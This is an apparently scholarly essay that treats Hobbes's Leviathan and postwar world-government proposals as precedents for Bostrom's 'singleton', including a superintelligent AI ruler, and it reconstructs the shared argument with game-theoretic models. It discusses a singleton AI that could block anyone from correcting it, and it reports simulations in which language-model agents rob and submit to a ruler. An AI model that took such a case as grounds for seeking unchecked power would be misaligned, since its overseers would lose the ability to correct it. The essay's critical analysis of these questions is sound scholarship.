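# Hobbes's Leviathan and World Government as Precedents for a Singleton AI

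## The argument that Hobbes, world federalists and singleton theorists share

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who live without a common power over them fall into war, and that they can escape it only by submitting to a ruler with unlimited authority. Two later groups reached similar conclusions on a larger scale. After the atomic bombings of 1945, world federalists held that states could be safe from one another only under a world government. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers who study advanced AI have held that the world may need a single highest authority, which Nick Bostrom named a *singleton*, and that this authority could be a machine.

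Hobbes's argument and the case for world government can serve as precedents for the case for a singleton AI because all three rest on the same premises. If a premise fails for people or for states, anyone who applies it to AI has to show what is different about AI. Even if a premise held for the people of seventeenth-century England, someone still has to show that it holds for states or machines.

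### Three settings

Hobbes wrote against the background of the English Civil War. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes his project as a search for rational principles for building a state that would not collapse from within. In Chapter XVIII of *Leviathan*, he writes of "this Civill Warre" as one his readers are still living through, and he blames it on the belief that King, Lords and Commons each held a share of supreme power. He expected the English to remember the lesson only until they forgot their miseries.

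The argument uses three terms from Hobbes. The *state of nature* is the condition of agents without a common power able to enforce agreements among them. A *sovereign* is the person or assembly that holds final authority and the force to back it; singleton theorists add that it could be a machine. People set up a sovereign by *covenant*, a mutual promise in which each agrees with every other to treat the sovereign's acts as their own.

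The world federalists were thinking of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, atomic scientists lobbied for international control of atomic energy, which they saw as a main task for a federal world government. Albert Einstein wrote in 1946 that such a government should settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and be the only body that controls offensive weapons. The United World Federalists, a campaigning organisation, was founded in 1947.

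These campaigners wanted to end *international anarchy*, the absence of any authority above states. States under anarchy still trade, sign treaties and live at peace for long stretches. The campaigners' remedy was a *world state*, a single government with binding law and superior force over the whole Earth. It could be federal, leaving national governments some powers of their own, or unitary. A *league* is much looser, because its members keep their independence and can leave. Campbell Craig recounts in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) that the campaign lost strength once the United States and the Soviet Union settled into the Cold War. One surprising exception he notes is that around 1960 two American "realists", Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, both concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, although their school usually dismisses world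 government as utopian.

No particular war prompted the third body of thought. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote up informal remarks he had published in 2002, and a philosophy journal printed the short note in 2006. Most of the conflicts he discusses lie in the future, such as arms races in weapons that nobody has built yet. He includes a *superintelligence*, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, as one of several possible rulers. Later writers gave superintelligence a larger role. In *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, Torres (2019) argued that new technologies are putting so much destructive power into private hands that states are losing the ability to enforce the law, and that the only plausible escape is a world order under a "friendly" superintelligence. "Friendly" here is close to what AI researchers now call *aligned*, which describes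 an AI whose aims and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend.

### The four premises

None of these writers set the argument out as a numbered list. A reconstruction that fits all three groups runs as follows:

1. Without a common power over them, even agents who prefer peace are insecure.
2. Promises that nobody enforces do not remove the insecurity.
3. Only a power superior to all the parties can enforce their promises.
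4. Life under such a power is better than the conflict.

*Conclusion:* the parties should accept such a power.

Premise 1 covers peaceful agents as well as aggressors, which gives the argument much of its force. Hobbes held that because some people pursue conquest for pleasure, beyond what their safety requires, even those content to live "within modest bounds" could not survive for long if they only defended themselves. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a danger that does not depend on anyone's taste for conquest, in which every state has strong reason to use a technology destructively, although all of them would be better off if none did.

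Hobbes wrote that covenants are "but words, and breath", and that whatever force they have comes from the public sword. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and campaigner, made the same point about treaties. *Russell's leviathan* (Lippincott, 1990) quotes an essay from the First World War in which he wrote that international law amounts to nothing unless it has enough armed force behind it to compel a disobedient nation. Bostrom cites the Cold War as evidence, because both superpowers lived for decades in fear of nuclear annihilation and accepted that the danger was real, yet managed only limited disarmament.

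The word "only" in premise 3 makes it the most demanding of the four. Russell took it literally. In November 1945 he told the House of Lords that he saw little hope in making the United Nations the sole holder of atomic bombs, because whoever held them would have to be strong enough to fight a great power, and the United Nations was not. Bostrom is more careful. He says that some coordination problems *may* be unsolvable while many independent agencies share the top level, and in a note to the 2019 paper he grants that states dealt successfully with ozone depletion through a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. That success shows that the premise cannot hold for every global problem, but it does not refute the premise for arms races, where a cheat stands to gain much more.

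The three groups differ most over premise 4. Hobbes held it in its strongest form. He thought the worst hardship that any form of government can bring on the people in general is "scarce sensible" beside the miseries of civil war, so any sovereign able to protect its subjects will do. Russell also accepted whatever government could stop war between nations, but he expected its harshness to pass. In *Power* (1938) he wrote that a world free from the fear of war would in time find ways to curb its rulers. Bostrom holds only that *some* singletons would be better than the alternative and that others would be worse, and he warns that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. In 2019 he set out the case for much stronger global governance but declined to say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

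This weaker version of premise 4 changes the conclusion. Hobbes could tell his readers to submit to whatever effective ruler they had. In Bostrom's version, the parties have reason to accept a superior power only if they can know beforehand that it will be good, or can correct it afterwards. Correcting it may be impossible, because a power that can prevent every threat to its supremacy can also prevent others from correcting it.

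The argument also needs premise 3 to rule out every arrangement between rule by a superior power and conflict without one, because premise 4 compares only those two conditions. If a league, a balance of forces or habits of cooperation gave the parties enough security, they could accept that a single ruler is better than war and still have good reason to refuse one.

The following sections examine these premises, starting with Hobbes's account of why peaceful agents fight, which is the mechanism behind premises 1 and 2. The section on his sovereign examines how far superior the power in premise 3 has to be, and the sections on world government and on a superintelligent ruler examine whether the four premises still hold when the argument moves from people to states and then to AI. The premises give the parties a reason to accept a single power but don't explain how one could come into being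 or what it would take to build one, so that question is also examined. Premise 4 then faces two challenges, the differences between a machine and a human ruler, and Immanuel Kant's objection that a world state would end as a despotism. Asking whether peace needs a single ruler at all tests the "only" in premise 3.

### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In his account, this agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

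The definition leaves open who or what the agency is. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine whose plans no other entity was strong enough to thwart. Bostrom also allows for singletons with no ruler in the ordinary sense. If all advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, he would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as a single agency.

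His oddest case is a moral code that enforces itself by telling its followers to favor one another. Once enough people follow the code and can check who else does, outsiders gain by joining, so it may spread to everyone. If it is also detailed enough to coordinate action across all of world society, it counts as a singleton, even though nobody is in charge.

World government is therefore one kind of singleton among many, and not every world government is a singleton. Bostrom points out that a government of the Earth would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach. By the same reasoning, a world federation would not be one if a member could arm against the central government and win. Hobbes's sovereign is not a singleton either, because it is supreme within its own territory but cannot be sure of stopping other sovereigns.

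The self-enforcing code is a problem for premise 3 because the parties hold one another to the rules, with nobody above them. A defender could reply that the followers, taken together, are the superior power. But then any working system of mutual enforcement, including a strong league, would also count, and premise 3 would no longer exclude much. Hobbes's argument, if it succeeds, seems to support only singletons with an identifiable ruler, human or machine, which is a narrower class than Bostrom's.

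A singleton with a ruler could still leave people free to pursue their own aims under one set of laws, as in a liberal democracy, which is Bostrom's comparison. A superintelligent singleton might guarantee security and do little else, so that its inhabitants would hardly notice it from day to day. Bostrom also thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form some type of singleton. A person could accept this forecast and reject the advice in the four-premise argument, or the reverse.

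### Likeness and influence

Sharing an argument with Hobbes does not prove that later writers took it from him, and the evidence that they did is weaker for the singleton theorists than for the world federalists.

Hobbes did not extend the argument to states. He compared kings to gladiators, with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another, but he thought this posture protected their subjects' industry and did not lead to the misery that individuals suffer without a government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads this as the first statement of the view that a world state is unnecessary. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French cleric, took the reasoning further in 1713, when he argued that self-preservation should lead the princes of Europe to form a permanent federation, with a congress to judge their disputes and joint force against any member that defied it.

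The best evidence of a debt to Hobbes in the atomic age concerns Russell. He had written an essay on Hobbes as a student at Cambridge in the 1890s, and in *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945) he wrote that every valid argument Hobbes gives for government is also valid for international government. Yet he did not mention Hobbes when he proposed, in the years just after the war, that the United States use its monopoly of atomic bombs to force the Soviet Union to give up developing its own. Lippincott calls the outlook of those statements unmistakably Hobbesian. Russell's earlier writing makes this interpretation reasonable but does not prove it. Einstein's call for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons also resembles Hobbes's argument, but the resemblance alone does not establish that he drew on Hobbes.

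There is even less evidence that Hobbes influenced Bostrom. Neither Bostrom's note nor the 2019 paper lists Hobbes in its references. The note cites works on nanotechnology and space colonisation, and a book by Robert Wright for the long historical trend toward larger social units. The 2019 paper does describe the present world order as "semi-anarchic" and cites a survey of anarchy in international relations, a field that treats Hobbes as the model realist. Some of Hobbes's thinking may have reached Bostrom through that field, though such a citation is weak evidence.

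Other writers on AI make the connection themselves. The newsletter essay *lev ai athan* likens the sovereign's monopoly on violence to an AI's monopoly on certain decisive capabilities, and discusses both Russell's nuclear proposal and Bostrom's singleton. Torres would base a machine-run world order on a "post-singularity social contract", using the language of the tradition Hobbes helped to start ("singularity" is a common name for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence). *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) uses the name Leviathan without Hobbes's argument. Its Leviathan is an AI that compels nobody and that people would accept because they want to know more, whereas Hobbes's subjects accept their sovereign because they are afraid.

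## How the lack of a common power makes peaceful agents fight

The argument's first two premises are that peaceful agents are insecure without a common power and that unenforced promises do not make them secure. Both come from a few pages of *Leviathan*. In Chapter XIII, Hobbes tries to derive war from ordinary wants, without supposing that people are cruel. His account offended many of his first readers. Hoekstra explains in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind* (2007) that, on the orthodox Christian view, man's natural condition was the one God created, before Adam's sin corrupted it. Critics therefore accused Hobbes of impiety for calling it a misery.

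### From equality to war

Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal, meaning that no difference between them is big enough to settle who gives way to whom. No stable ranking therefore forms by itself. People differ in strength, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thinks minds are even more equal than bodies, because prudence is only experience, and people gain it equally when they spend equal time on the same things. If one person were invulnerable, that person would have nothing to fear and the others would have little hope in fighting, so the argument would fail.

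Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so when two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Usually they want it for their own survival, though sometimes only for pleasure. In Hobbes's example, a farmer who plants, sows and builds can expect others to join forces and take the crop, and perhaps the farmer's life or liberty. Once the invaders have the land, they face the same danger from the next group. Hoekstra notes that people cannot avoid this conflict by living quietly, because a well-kept plot gives others a reason to invade.

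This danger breeds distrust, which Hobbes calls *diffidence*. Anyone might be an invader, so the safest course is to strike first and keep mastering others until no remaining power is a threat. He calls this *anticipation* and says it is no more than self-preservation requires. He adds another cause of fighting that has little to do with safety or goods. People want their companions to value them as highly as they value themselves, and where no common power restrains them, they will fight over a word, a smile or a different opinion.

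Hobbes lists three principal causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people invade for gain; diffidence, or distrust, which makes them invade for safety; and glory, which makes them invade for reputation. The result is a war of every man against every man. By war he means a known readiness to fight, for as long as there is no assurance to the contrary, just as foul weather means a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. A year without a killing can still be a year of war, which makes his thesis easier to satisfy than it sounds. The definition also explains why this condition does so much harm even when there is little fighting, because people who cannot count on keeping a harvest will not plant one.

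### Why distrust matters more than greed or pride

Competition alone need not end in violence, since people can often share a thing or do without it. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, points out that some meetings involve no competition, and others concern goods that neither party needs to live. On his reading, violence is unavoidable only when all the parties need the same indivisible thing to survive. Hobbes's argument does not require such cases to be common. A local or temporary shortage will produce some, and knowing that a hungry neighbour may kill is enough to make everyone wary, including people who currently have plenty.

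Scarcity and fear can then reinforce each other, because frightened people plant less, food runs short, and more neighbours become desperate. Eggers uses this loop to answer an old puzzle about how a sovereign, who cannot produce food, could help if the trouble were simply a lack of goods. People grow more when they expect the sovereign's protection to let them keep what they grow.

Scholars disagree about how much glory contributes to conflict. Eggers thinks it makes conflict worse but doesn't start it. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, give it a larger role. They argue that a reputation for weakness invites attack, while a reputation for taking revenge deters attackers and attracts allies, so concern for safety gives even a modest person a reason to answer an insult with force. If they are right, much of the violence that seems to come from pride comes indirectly from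 distrust.

Commentators often sort the inhabitants of the state of nature into *moderates* and *dominators*, terms that Gregory Kavka introduced. A dominator would rather conquer a peaceful neighbour than live beside one, and a moderate would rather have peace. Hobbes derives the need for anticipation before he mentions anyone who enjoys conquest, and he introduces those people with the word "Also". Schaefer and Sohn and Eggers both take this order as evidence that dominators aggravate the war but are not its basic cause.

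The first premise depends a good deal on whether distrust alone can cause war. If it can, good character gives no protection unless other people can see it. If war instead required aggressive people, finding and restraining them might be enough, and everyone else could live without a ruler.

Distrust is only one of Hobbes's three causes of war. Hoekstra regards having three as a strength of the theory, because earlier writers tended to assume that people were naturally greedy, timid or proud, while Hobbes could derive war from any of these traits. War comes sooner in a mixed population, since the timid have more to fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the underlying reason for war as still an open question. It might be short-sightedness, unruly passions, or a trap that catches perfectly rational people.

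### The argument as a game

Game theorists have taken an interest in the idea that rational people can be trapped into fighting. They describe a conflict by listing what each party gains or loses under every combination of choices. Two parties, each deciding whether to attack or stay peaceful, are enough to show how Hobbes's argument might work. The numbers below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

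| What happens to one party | Assurance game | Assurance game, strong first strike | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay peaceful | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It attacks an unprepared rival | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Both attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A rival attacks it unprepared | 0 | −7 | 0 |

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each party does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An attacker gets 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against another attacker. Two rational parties therefore both attack and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by staying peaceful. John Rawls called Hobbes's state of nature the classical example of this game, and David Gauthier, in a 1969 book that began much of the modern debate, compared it to the problem of international disarmament.

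The prisoner's dilemma reading of Hobbes gives fear no role. Hobbes's moderates would not attack a neighbour they knew to be harmless, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would. In books published in 1986, Kavka and Jean Hampton considered a repeated version of the dilemma, in which reputation and future dealings give people reasons to cooperate. Hampton then explained the violence by supposing that some people are too short-sighted to notice that they will meet again. Schaefer and Sohn object that Hobbes never says war breaks out only when fools are involved.

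Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, instead uses the *assurance game*, in which each party does best when both stay peaceful and attacks only if it isn't assured that the other will stay peaceful too. The game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

How much assurance does a moderate person need? Let *p* be the chance that the other party attacks. With the payoffs in the first column, staying peaceful brings on average

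3(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 3 − 3*p*,

and attacking brings

2(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 2 − *p*.

Peace is the better choice when 3 − 3*p* is greater than 2 − *p*, that is, when *p* is below 1/2. A moderate who thinks the neighbour will probably stay peaceful should therefore stay peaceful too, so these payoffs need not lead to a war of all against all.

The threshold depends on the stakes, though. Peace is the better choice while *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is what a party loses by attacking a peaceful rival instead of keeping the peace, and *b* is the extra harm of being caught unprepared instead of fighting back. In the first column, *a* and *b* are both 1, so the threshold is 1/2. In the second column, surprise is far more effective. The attacker gets 2.8 and the victim −7, so *a* is 0.2, *b* is 8, and the threshold falls to 0.2/8.2, or about 2.4%.

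Someone with these payoffs prefers peace to conquest and would be delighted if both sides disarmed. Yet attacking is the better choice even when the neighbour is 97% likely to be harmless. This person is Hobbes's moderate, and the example shows that slight suspicion can lead to an attack when striking first brings such a large advantage.

The neighbour faces the same calculation, which makes matters worse. A moderate who is certain that the neighbour is also a moderate must still ask what the neighbour believes. A neighbour who sees a 3% risk of attack should strike, so two moderates can fear each other mainly because each thinks the other may be afraid.

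Schaefer and Sohn object to Moehler that people can communicate, signal their intentions or take turns, and that mutual peace is already an equilibrium in an assurance game, meaning that neither side gains by being the only one to break it. So the simple game permits war but does not predict it. Talk becomes less useful once some of the neighbours may be dominators, because a dominator has every reason to offer the same reassurances as a moderate.

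Dodds and Shoemaker (2002), in *Why We Can't All Just Get Along*, therefore combine the two games. Dominators act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and moderates act as if they were in an assurance game. They call a meeting between the two types an *assurance dilemma*. The dominator attacks whatever the moderate does, so a moderate who knows this also attacks, to get 1 instead of 0. Eggers accepts the mixture but thinks the fear behind it needs a source, which he finds in contests for vital goods that the parties cannot divide and where no peaceful outcome would suit both.

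In a model that Hun Chung published in 2015, people do not know whether they face a moderate or a dominator. War is the only equilibrium if dominators make up a substantial share of the population, or if people place an arbitrarily high value on their own lives. The value of life matters because, in the formula above, the threshold falls towards zero as *b* grows without limit, so any suspicion justifies an attack. Schaefer and Sohn reply that Hobbes did not put an unlimited value on survival. He wrote that the pains of life can be so great that people come to count death among the goods.

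Eggers instead suggests that people in such danger will choose whatever rules out the worst outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. This rule leads even moderates to war. But it seems too strong as an account of rational fear, since anyone who followed it consistently would attack to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. Hobbes's argument needs a danger large enough to act on, and the 2.4% example suggests that such a danger can still be small.

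In Peter Vanderschraaf's 2006 computer model, players of many different characters learned from experience. Even a tiny share of dominators tended to lead the whole population to attack, but peace held when there were none. Schaefer and Sohn model agents who range from altruists to aggressors, care about how much they own compared with others, and are unsure of one another's preferences. They prove that war is the only equilibrium among these agents, even if no dominators exist.

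They call the process *trust-unravelling*. Suppose that 3 people in 100 will attack whatever happens. Anyone whose own threshold is below 3% now has reason to attack, and if there are 7 such people, the risk rises to 10%. That gives people with thresholds between 3% and 10% reason to attack too, and so on. The process stops if the risk reaches a level below everyone else's threshold. Whether everyone in a real population ends up attacking depends on how nervous its members are and how much advantage a surprise attack gives, which nobody can settle by deduction alone.

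### What a penalty changes

Both games help explain what a common power is for. In Chapter XV, Hobbes wrote that the punishment for breaking a covenant must outweigh the benefit people expect from breaking it. Hoekstra similarly describes the sovereign's role as changing incentives so that people gain more from cooperation than from conflict.

The prisoner's dilemma makes this precise. Let *F* be an attacker's expected penalty. Attacking a peaceful neighbour now brings 4 − *F*, compared with 3 for peace, and attacking a neighbour who also attacks brings 1 − *F*, compared with 0 for peace. Once *F* is above 1, peace is the better choice whatever the neighbour does.

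This is an expected penalty, so the actual punishment has to be larger if some attackers escape. A sovereign who catches half of them must impose a punishment worth more than 2, and one who catches a tenth must impose a punishment worth more than 10. A sovereign can therefore make up for poor detection with harsher punishment, or punish less harshly by watching people more closely.

A penalty works differently in the assurance game, where a moderate already prefers peace and needs only enough confidence in the neighbour. An expected penalty of *F* raises the threshold from *a*/(*a* + *b*) to (*a* + *F*)/(*a* + *b*). With the payoffs in the first column, a penalty of 0.5 raises the threshold from 50% to 75%. With a strong first strike, a penalty of 1 raises it only from 2.4% to about 15%, and *F* would have to exceed 8 to make peace the better choice against a neighbour certain to attack.

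The sovereign seldom needs to go so far, because the same penalty applies to the neighbour, which makes an attack less likely and each party more willing to run the risk. Moehler therefore thinks that the sovereign's first task is to assure people that others will disarm if they do. A penalty's success can depend more on whether people believe it restrains everyone else than on how severe it is.

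The choice of game therefore affects how much support Hobbes gives to the third premise, that only a superior power can enforce promises. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to make attacking unprofitable, and a power stronger than all the parties is an obvious candidate. In an assurance game, the parties lack only confidence in one another, which they might in principle gain in other ways, such as by inspecting one another's weapons. Hobbes's text fits the assurance reading of moderates better, so his best account of why peaceful people fight leaves more room for remedies short of a ruler.

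### Violence where there is no state

Hobbes knew that readers might distrust a conclusion drawn from the passions, so he appealed to their own habits. He pointed out that they arm themselves for a journey, lock their doors at night and lock their chests even inside the house, although laws and armed officers exist to avenge any injury. These precautions are good evidence that people distrust one another, but much weaker evidence that distrust makes them strike first, because locking a door or chest is only defensive.

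Hobbes conceded that the state of nature had never existed over the whole world, but he claimed, on second-hand evidence, that people in many parts of America lived in it in his own day. Hoekstra traces his famous list of what the state of nature lacks, such as arts, letters and an account of time, to a convention of European travel writing. Since Columbus, authors had described foreign peoples with exaggerated lists of what they lacked.

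The American example is also problematic because Hobbes says the people there have no government except "the government of small families." If a family is enough to end the state of nature, then America is not an example of it. But if families can exist within the state of nature, the war there is not between every individual and every other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that competition, distrust and glory may be as disastrous among small groups as among individuals. That preserves Hobbes's account of conflict, but it implies that people can keep order within a group without the kind of sovereign he had in mind.

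Modern writers have looked for the answer in death rates. Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), compiled estimates from prehistoric burial sites and found that violence caused about 15% of deaths on average, ranging from none to 60% across sites. His figure for the twentieth-century world was about 3%, even including genocides and man-made famines. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson replied in *Pinker's List* (2013) that the sites were a selection of unusually violent cases and did not represent prehistory as a whole.

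Karl Widerquist and Grant McCall, in *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy* (2017), thought that stateless societies probably tend to be more violent than today's states. But they rejected the stronger claim that life without a state is bound to be intolerably violent, because some stateless peoples have kept violence low. Hobbes needs something close to the stronger claim, since he wants his readers to prefer almost any government to none.

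Even perfect data on death rates would not test Hobbes's explanation, because people may kill for revenge or food without fearing that their victims were about to attack. A low death rate would not refute him outright, because he defines war as the readiness to fight, which includes armed neighbours watching one another nervously for a generation without fighting. But the more peaceful the record of a stateless people, the harder it is to believe that their lives were as wretched as he said.

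### Simulated states of nature

Some researchers have built artificial societies to test Hobbes's account. These simulations can show whether agents with given aims fight under given conditions, and how changing the conditions affects the outcome, but they cannot show that human beings have those aims. Their results also need careful reading, because a programmer can easily write the conclusion into the rules.

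In *Escaping the State of Nature*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, Long (2019) trained four agents with reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The agents started in the corners of a board of sixteen squares and claimed territory as they moved. On each turn, an agent earned a point for every square it held. It gained 10 points for invading another agent's land and lost 25 for being invaded. Long thought Hobbes's assumption of equality suits such agents unusually well because they can all run the same code.

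Ordinary learners kept invading one another, and their scores improved only slowly and erratically. Long then gave the agents three additions drawn from Hobbes. Each agent learned from every other agent's moves as if they were its own, a majority could vote to place everyone under a sovereign, and a successful vote gave every agent a bonus. Over 250,000 steps, invasions fell to roughly zero.

The fall is less impressive than it looks because, after a successful vote, the rules forced every agent to stay at home and farm until the next vote, so invasions had to stop. The agents learned to vote for the sovereign, and the bonus rewarded them for doing so. Ordinary learners could receive the same bonus, but Long did not let them learn from it. He also tested the three additions only together, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the sovereign or the shared learning made the difference.

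Long's most useful result for the debate about games came from setting peaceful and aggressive agents against each other and measuring their long-run scores. In about two-thirds of 15 runs, the scores matched an assurance game. Long attributed this to the rewards he had chosen, which made the loss from being invaded more than twice as large as the gain from invading. He noted that making invasion more tempting could turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. The state of nature may therefore have no single form, since people could face one game when land is plentiful and another when a raid would make them rich.

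A later experiment replaced the simple learners with language models. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, put nine agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into a world of food and land. Each day an agent could farm, trade, rob or donate. The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. Conceding permanently made the robber the victim's superior, who was supposed to offer protection in return. In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler, which took 21 days in the run the researchers charted in detail.

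Across 85 runs, robbery fell from 39.1% of all actions to 3.7% once a single ruler had emerged, and robberies that the victim resisted fell from 31.2% to 1.0%. Farming rose from 47.7% to 73.7% and trade from 13.2% to 22.8%, but no agent ever donated anything.

The agents' instructions explain much of this. Dai and colleagues told the agents that they were self-centred and suspicious of others, that glory mattered more than survival, and that they should rob whenever they ran short of food. The agents were also told that robbing a subordinate would bring no fame. The rules did not let a subordinate refuse a superior, which accounts for most of the drop in resistance.

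Agents could grow more food than they needed on average, although the researchers describe the starting conditions as scarce. Each agent began with ten units of land, and a day's farming yielded the amount of land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. The average yield was five units of food, and an agent needed only one a day. Hunger is therefore an unlikely cause of the early robberies, and the instructions about suspicion and status are a more likely one.

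Changing other settings gave mixed support to Hobbes. Agents that remembered more of the past tended to come under a single ruler sooner, apparently because they could recall having lost. Raising or lowering the numbers for aggressiveness and greed made little difference, but Dai and colleagues suspect this was because individual words in the instructions had little effect on the model, so the result may not support the view that war does not depend on aggressive characters. When the researchers restricted the model to its more probable responses, the agents did nothing but rob and resist, and a common ruler emerged late or not at all.

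GPT-3.5 is now an old and weak model, and stronger ones might behave differently under the same rules. Simulations have also grown. AgentSociety, a 2025 project that Dai and colleagues cite, runs more than ten thousand language-model agents, though it studies topics such as political polarisation and basic income. Language models are trained on human writing, including a great deal about Hobbes, so even in a larger simulation with stronger models, the agents might be imitating his account of the state of nature rather than arriving at the same behaviour independently.

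The nine agents also acquired their ruler differently than in the covenant Hobbes is best known for, where equals meet and promise one another to obey a third party. Each agent gave in to somebody who had repeatedly beaten it, and brought its own subordinates along. Hobbes called this sovereignty by acquisition, and held that a ruler who gains power this way has exactly the same rights as one the people choose.

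## What Hobbes's sovereign is and why he refused to limit it

Hobbes gave conquerors and chosen rulers the same rights because he thought people submit to both out of fear. In Chapter XX of *Leviathan*, he explains that the conquered fear their conqueror, while people who choose a ruler fear one another. He works out what those rights are by imagining equals who agree to have a ruler and asking what each of them must have promised.

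### What people promise one another

The promise rests on an account of representation in Chapter XVI, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. Hobbes writes that a person can own an action much as a person can own goods, and he calls the owner of an action its *author*. A representative, or *actor*, has *authority* to perform the action if the author permits it. For instance, when a merchant authorises an agent to buy a ship, the agent's signature commits the merchant, but only within the agent's instructions.

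Hobbes thinks a crowd is naturally just many individuals and becomes one person only when every member authorises the same representative. Therefore, before there is a sovereign, there is no "people" that could give orders, hold rights or make a contract.

Hobbes sets out the covenant in Chapter XVII, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*. Each person agrees with every other to authorise one man or assembly and to give up the right to govern themselves, on condition that the others do the same. *Hobbes's Social Contract*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, distinguishes two acts in this agreement. People *alienate* their right, meaning they give it up to somebody else, which keeps them out of the sovereign's way. They also *authorise* the sovereign to represent them, which makes whatever the sovereign does their own act.

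Hobbes added authorisation to his theory late. Skinner (2007) notes in *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* that the chapter on persons has no counterpart in Hobbes's earlier political works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjects in those earlier works only laid down their rights, and the sovereign still acted in its own name and bore the moral responsibility for what it did.

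Hobbes argues that an agreement to cooperate would not be enough without a sovereign to enforce it. People can unite for a battle, he says, but when the enemy has gone their interests differ and they fall out again. Bees and ants live together without a government, but he thinks people can't, partly because they compete for honour, many of them believe they could run public affairs better than those in charge, and they can use words to make good look like evil.

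This covenant requires less consent than it first appears to. In Chapter XVIII of *Leviathan*, a majority chooses the sovereign, and those who voted against the choice must accept it because they agreed to take part. Anyone who stayed away must also submit or remain at war with everybody else, who may then kill them without injustice.

Hobbes then concludes that a sovereign cannot injure a subject. By *injury* he means a wrong done to someone who has not authorised it, and subjects have authorised everything the sovereign does. A sovereign can still do evil. Hobbes says in Chapter XXI, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, that King David broke the law of nature and wronged God when he had Uriah killed, but did not wrong Uriah.

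### Why the sovereign promises nothing

People make the covenant with one another, not with the sovereign, so no subject can claim freedom by saying the sovereign broke it.

Hobbes defends this by arguing that a future monarch could make no binding promise to his subjects. He can't make one to the people as a whole, because they are not yet one person. He could make a separate promise to each individual, but Hobbes says these promises would be void once he took power, since any act that a subject called a breach would also be the subject's own act. And if one subject alleged a breach while another denied it, there would be no judge to decide between them, so they would have to settle the dispute by force. Hobbes thinks people see this easily when the sovereign is an assembly, since, he says, nobody is dull enough to imagine that the people of Rome made a contract with the Romans.

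In his point about separate promises, Hobbes assumes what he needs to prove. When the sovereign breaks a promise to a subject, the act is the subject's own only if the subject authorised the sovereign without limit. Yet in Chapter XVI Hobbes allows that people can limit what a representative may do for them, and that they then own only the acts within those limits. Subjects who had authorised a ruler only to defend the coast would not own a massacre he carried out inland. To show that subjects should never set such limits, Hobbes has to rely on his argument that there would be no judge to settle disputes between them and the sovereign.

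### The regress argument

Suppose that a law forbids the ruler to raise taxes without consent, and that the ruler raises them anyway, pleading an emergency. Someone has to decide whether the ruler has broken the law, and there are four possibilities:

- The ruler decides. The law then restrains only a ruler who chooses to obey it.
- A court decides, and has the force to punish the ruler. The court is then the real sovereign, and the same question arises about who can judge the court.
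- Each subject decides. Some will pay and others will refuse, and they will have no common judge on a matter they are ready to fight over.
- The ruler and the court each hold part of the supreme power, and neither can overrule the other. A serious dispute then ends only when one of them gives way or they go to war.

Hobbes gives his main argument against limiting the sovereign in Chapter XXIX, *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*. Anyone who sets the laws above the sovereign, he writes, also sets a judge above the sovereign with power to punish. That judge is a new sovereign, who needs a third to punish it, "and so continually without end". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the series can stop only at an authority with no limits. Hobbes accepts this because he cares much more that such an authority exists than about who holds it.

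He uses the same reasoning to identify the sovereign when titles are misleading. The kings of Sparta led its armies, but a board of magistrates called the ephors could limit their power. He therefore concludes that the ephors were sovereign (Chapter XIX, *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*). Likewise, a king elected for life is only a minister if some other body has the right to choose the next king.

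Hobbes rejects divided power because, he argues, a sovereign's main rights work only together. They include making the rules of property, judging disputes, commanding the army, raising money, appointing officials and deciding which doctrines people may teach. A sovereign can give away lesser rights, such as coining money, and still protect the subjects. But a judge without an army cannot enforce a ruling, and an army is useless without money. He thinks even control of doctrine is essential, because preachers can frighten people into rebellion.

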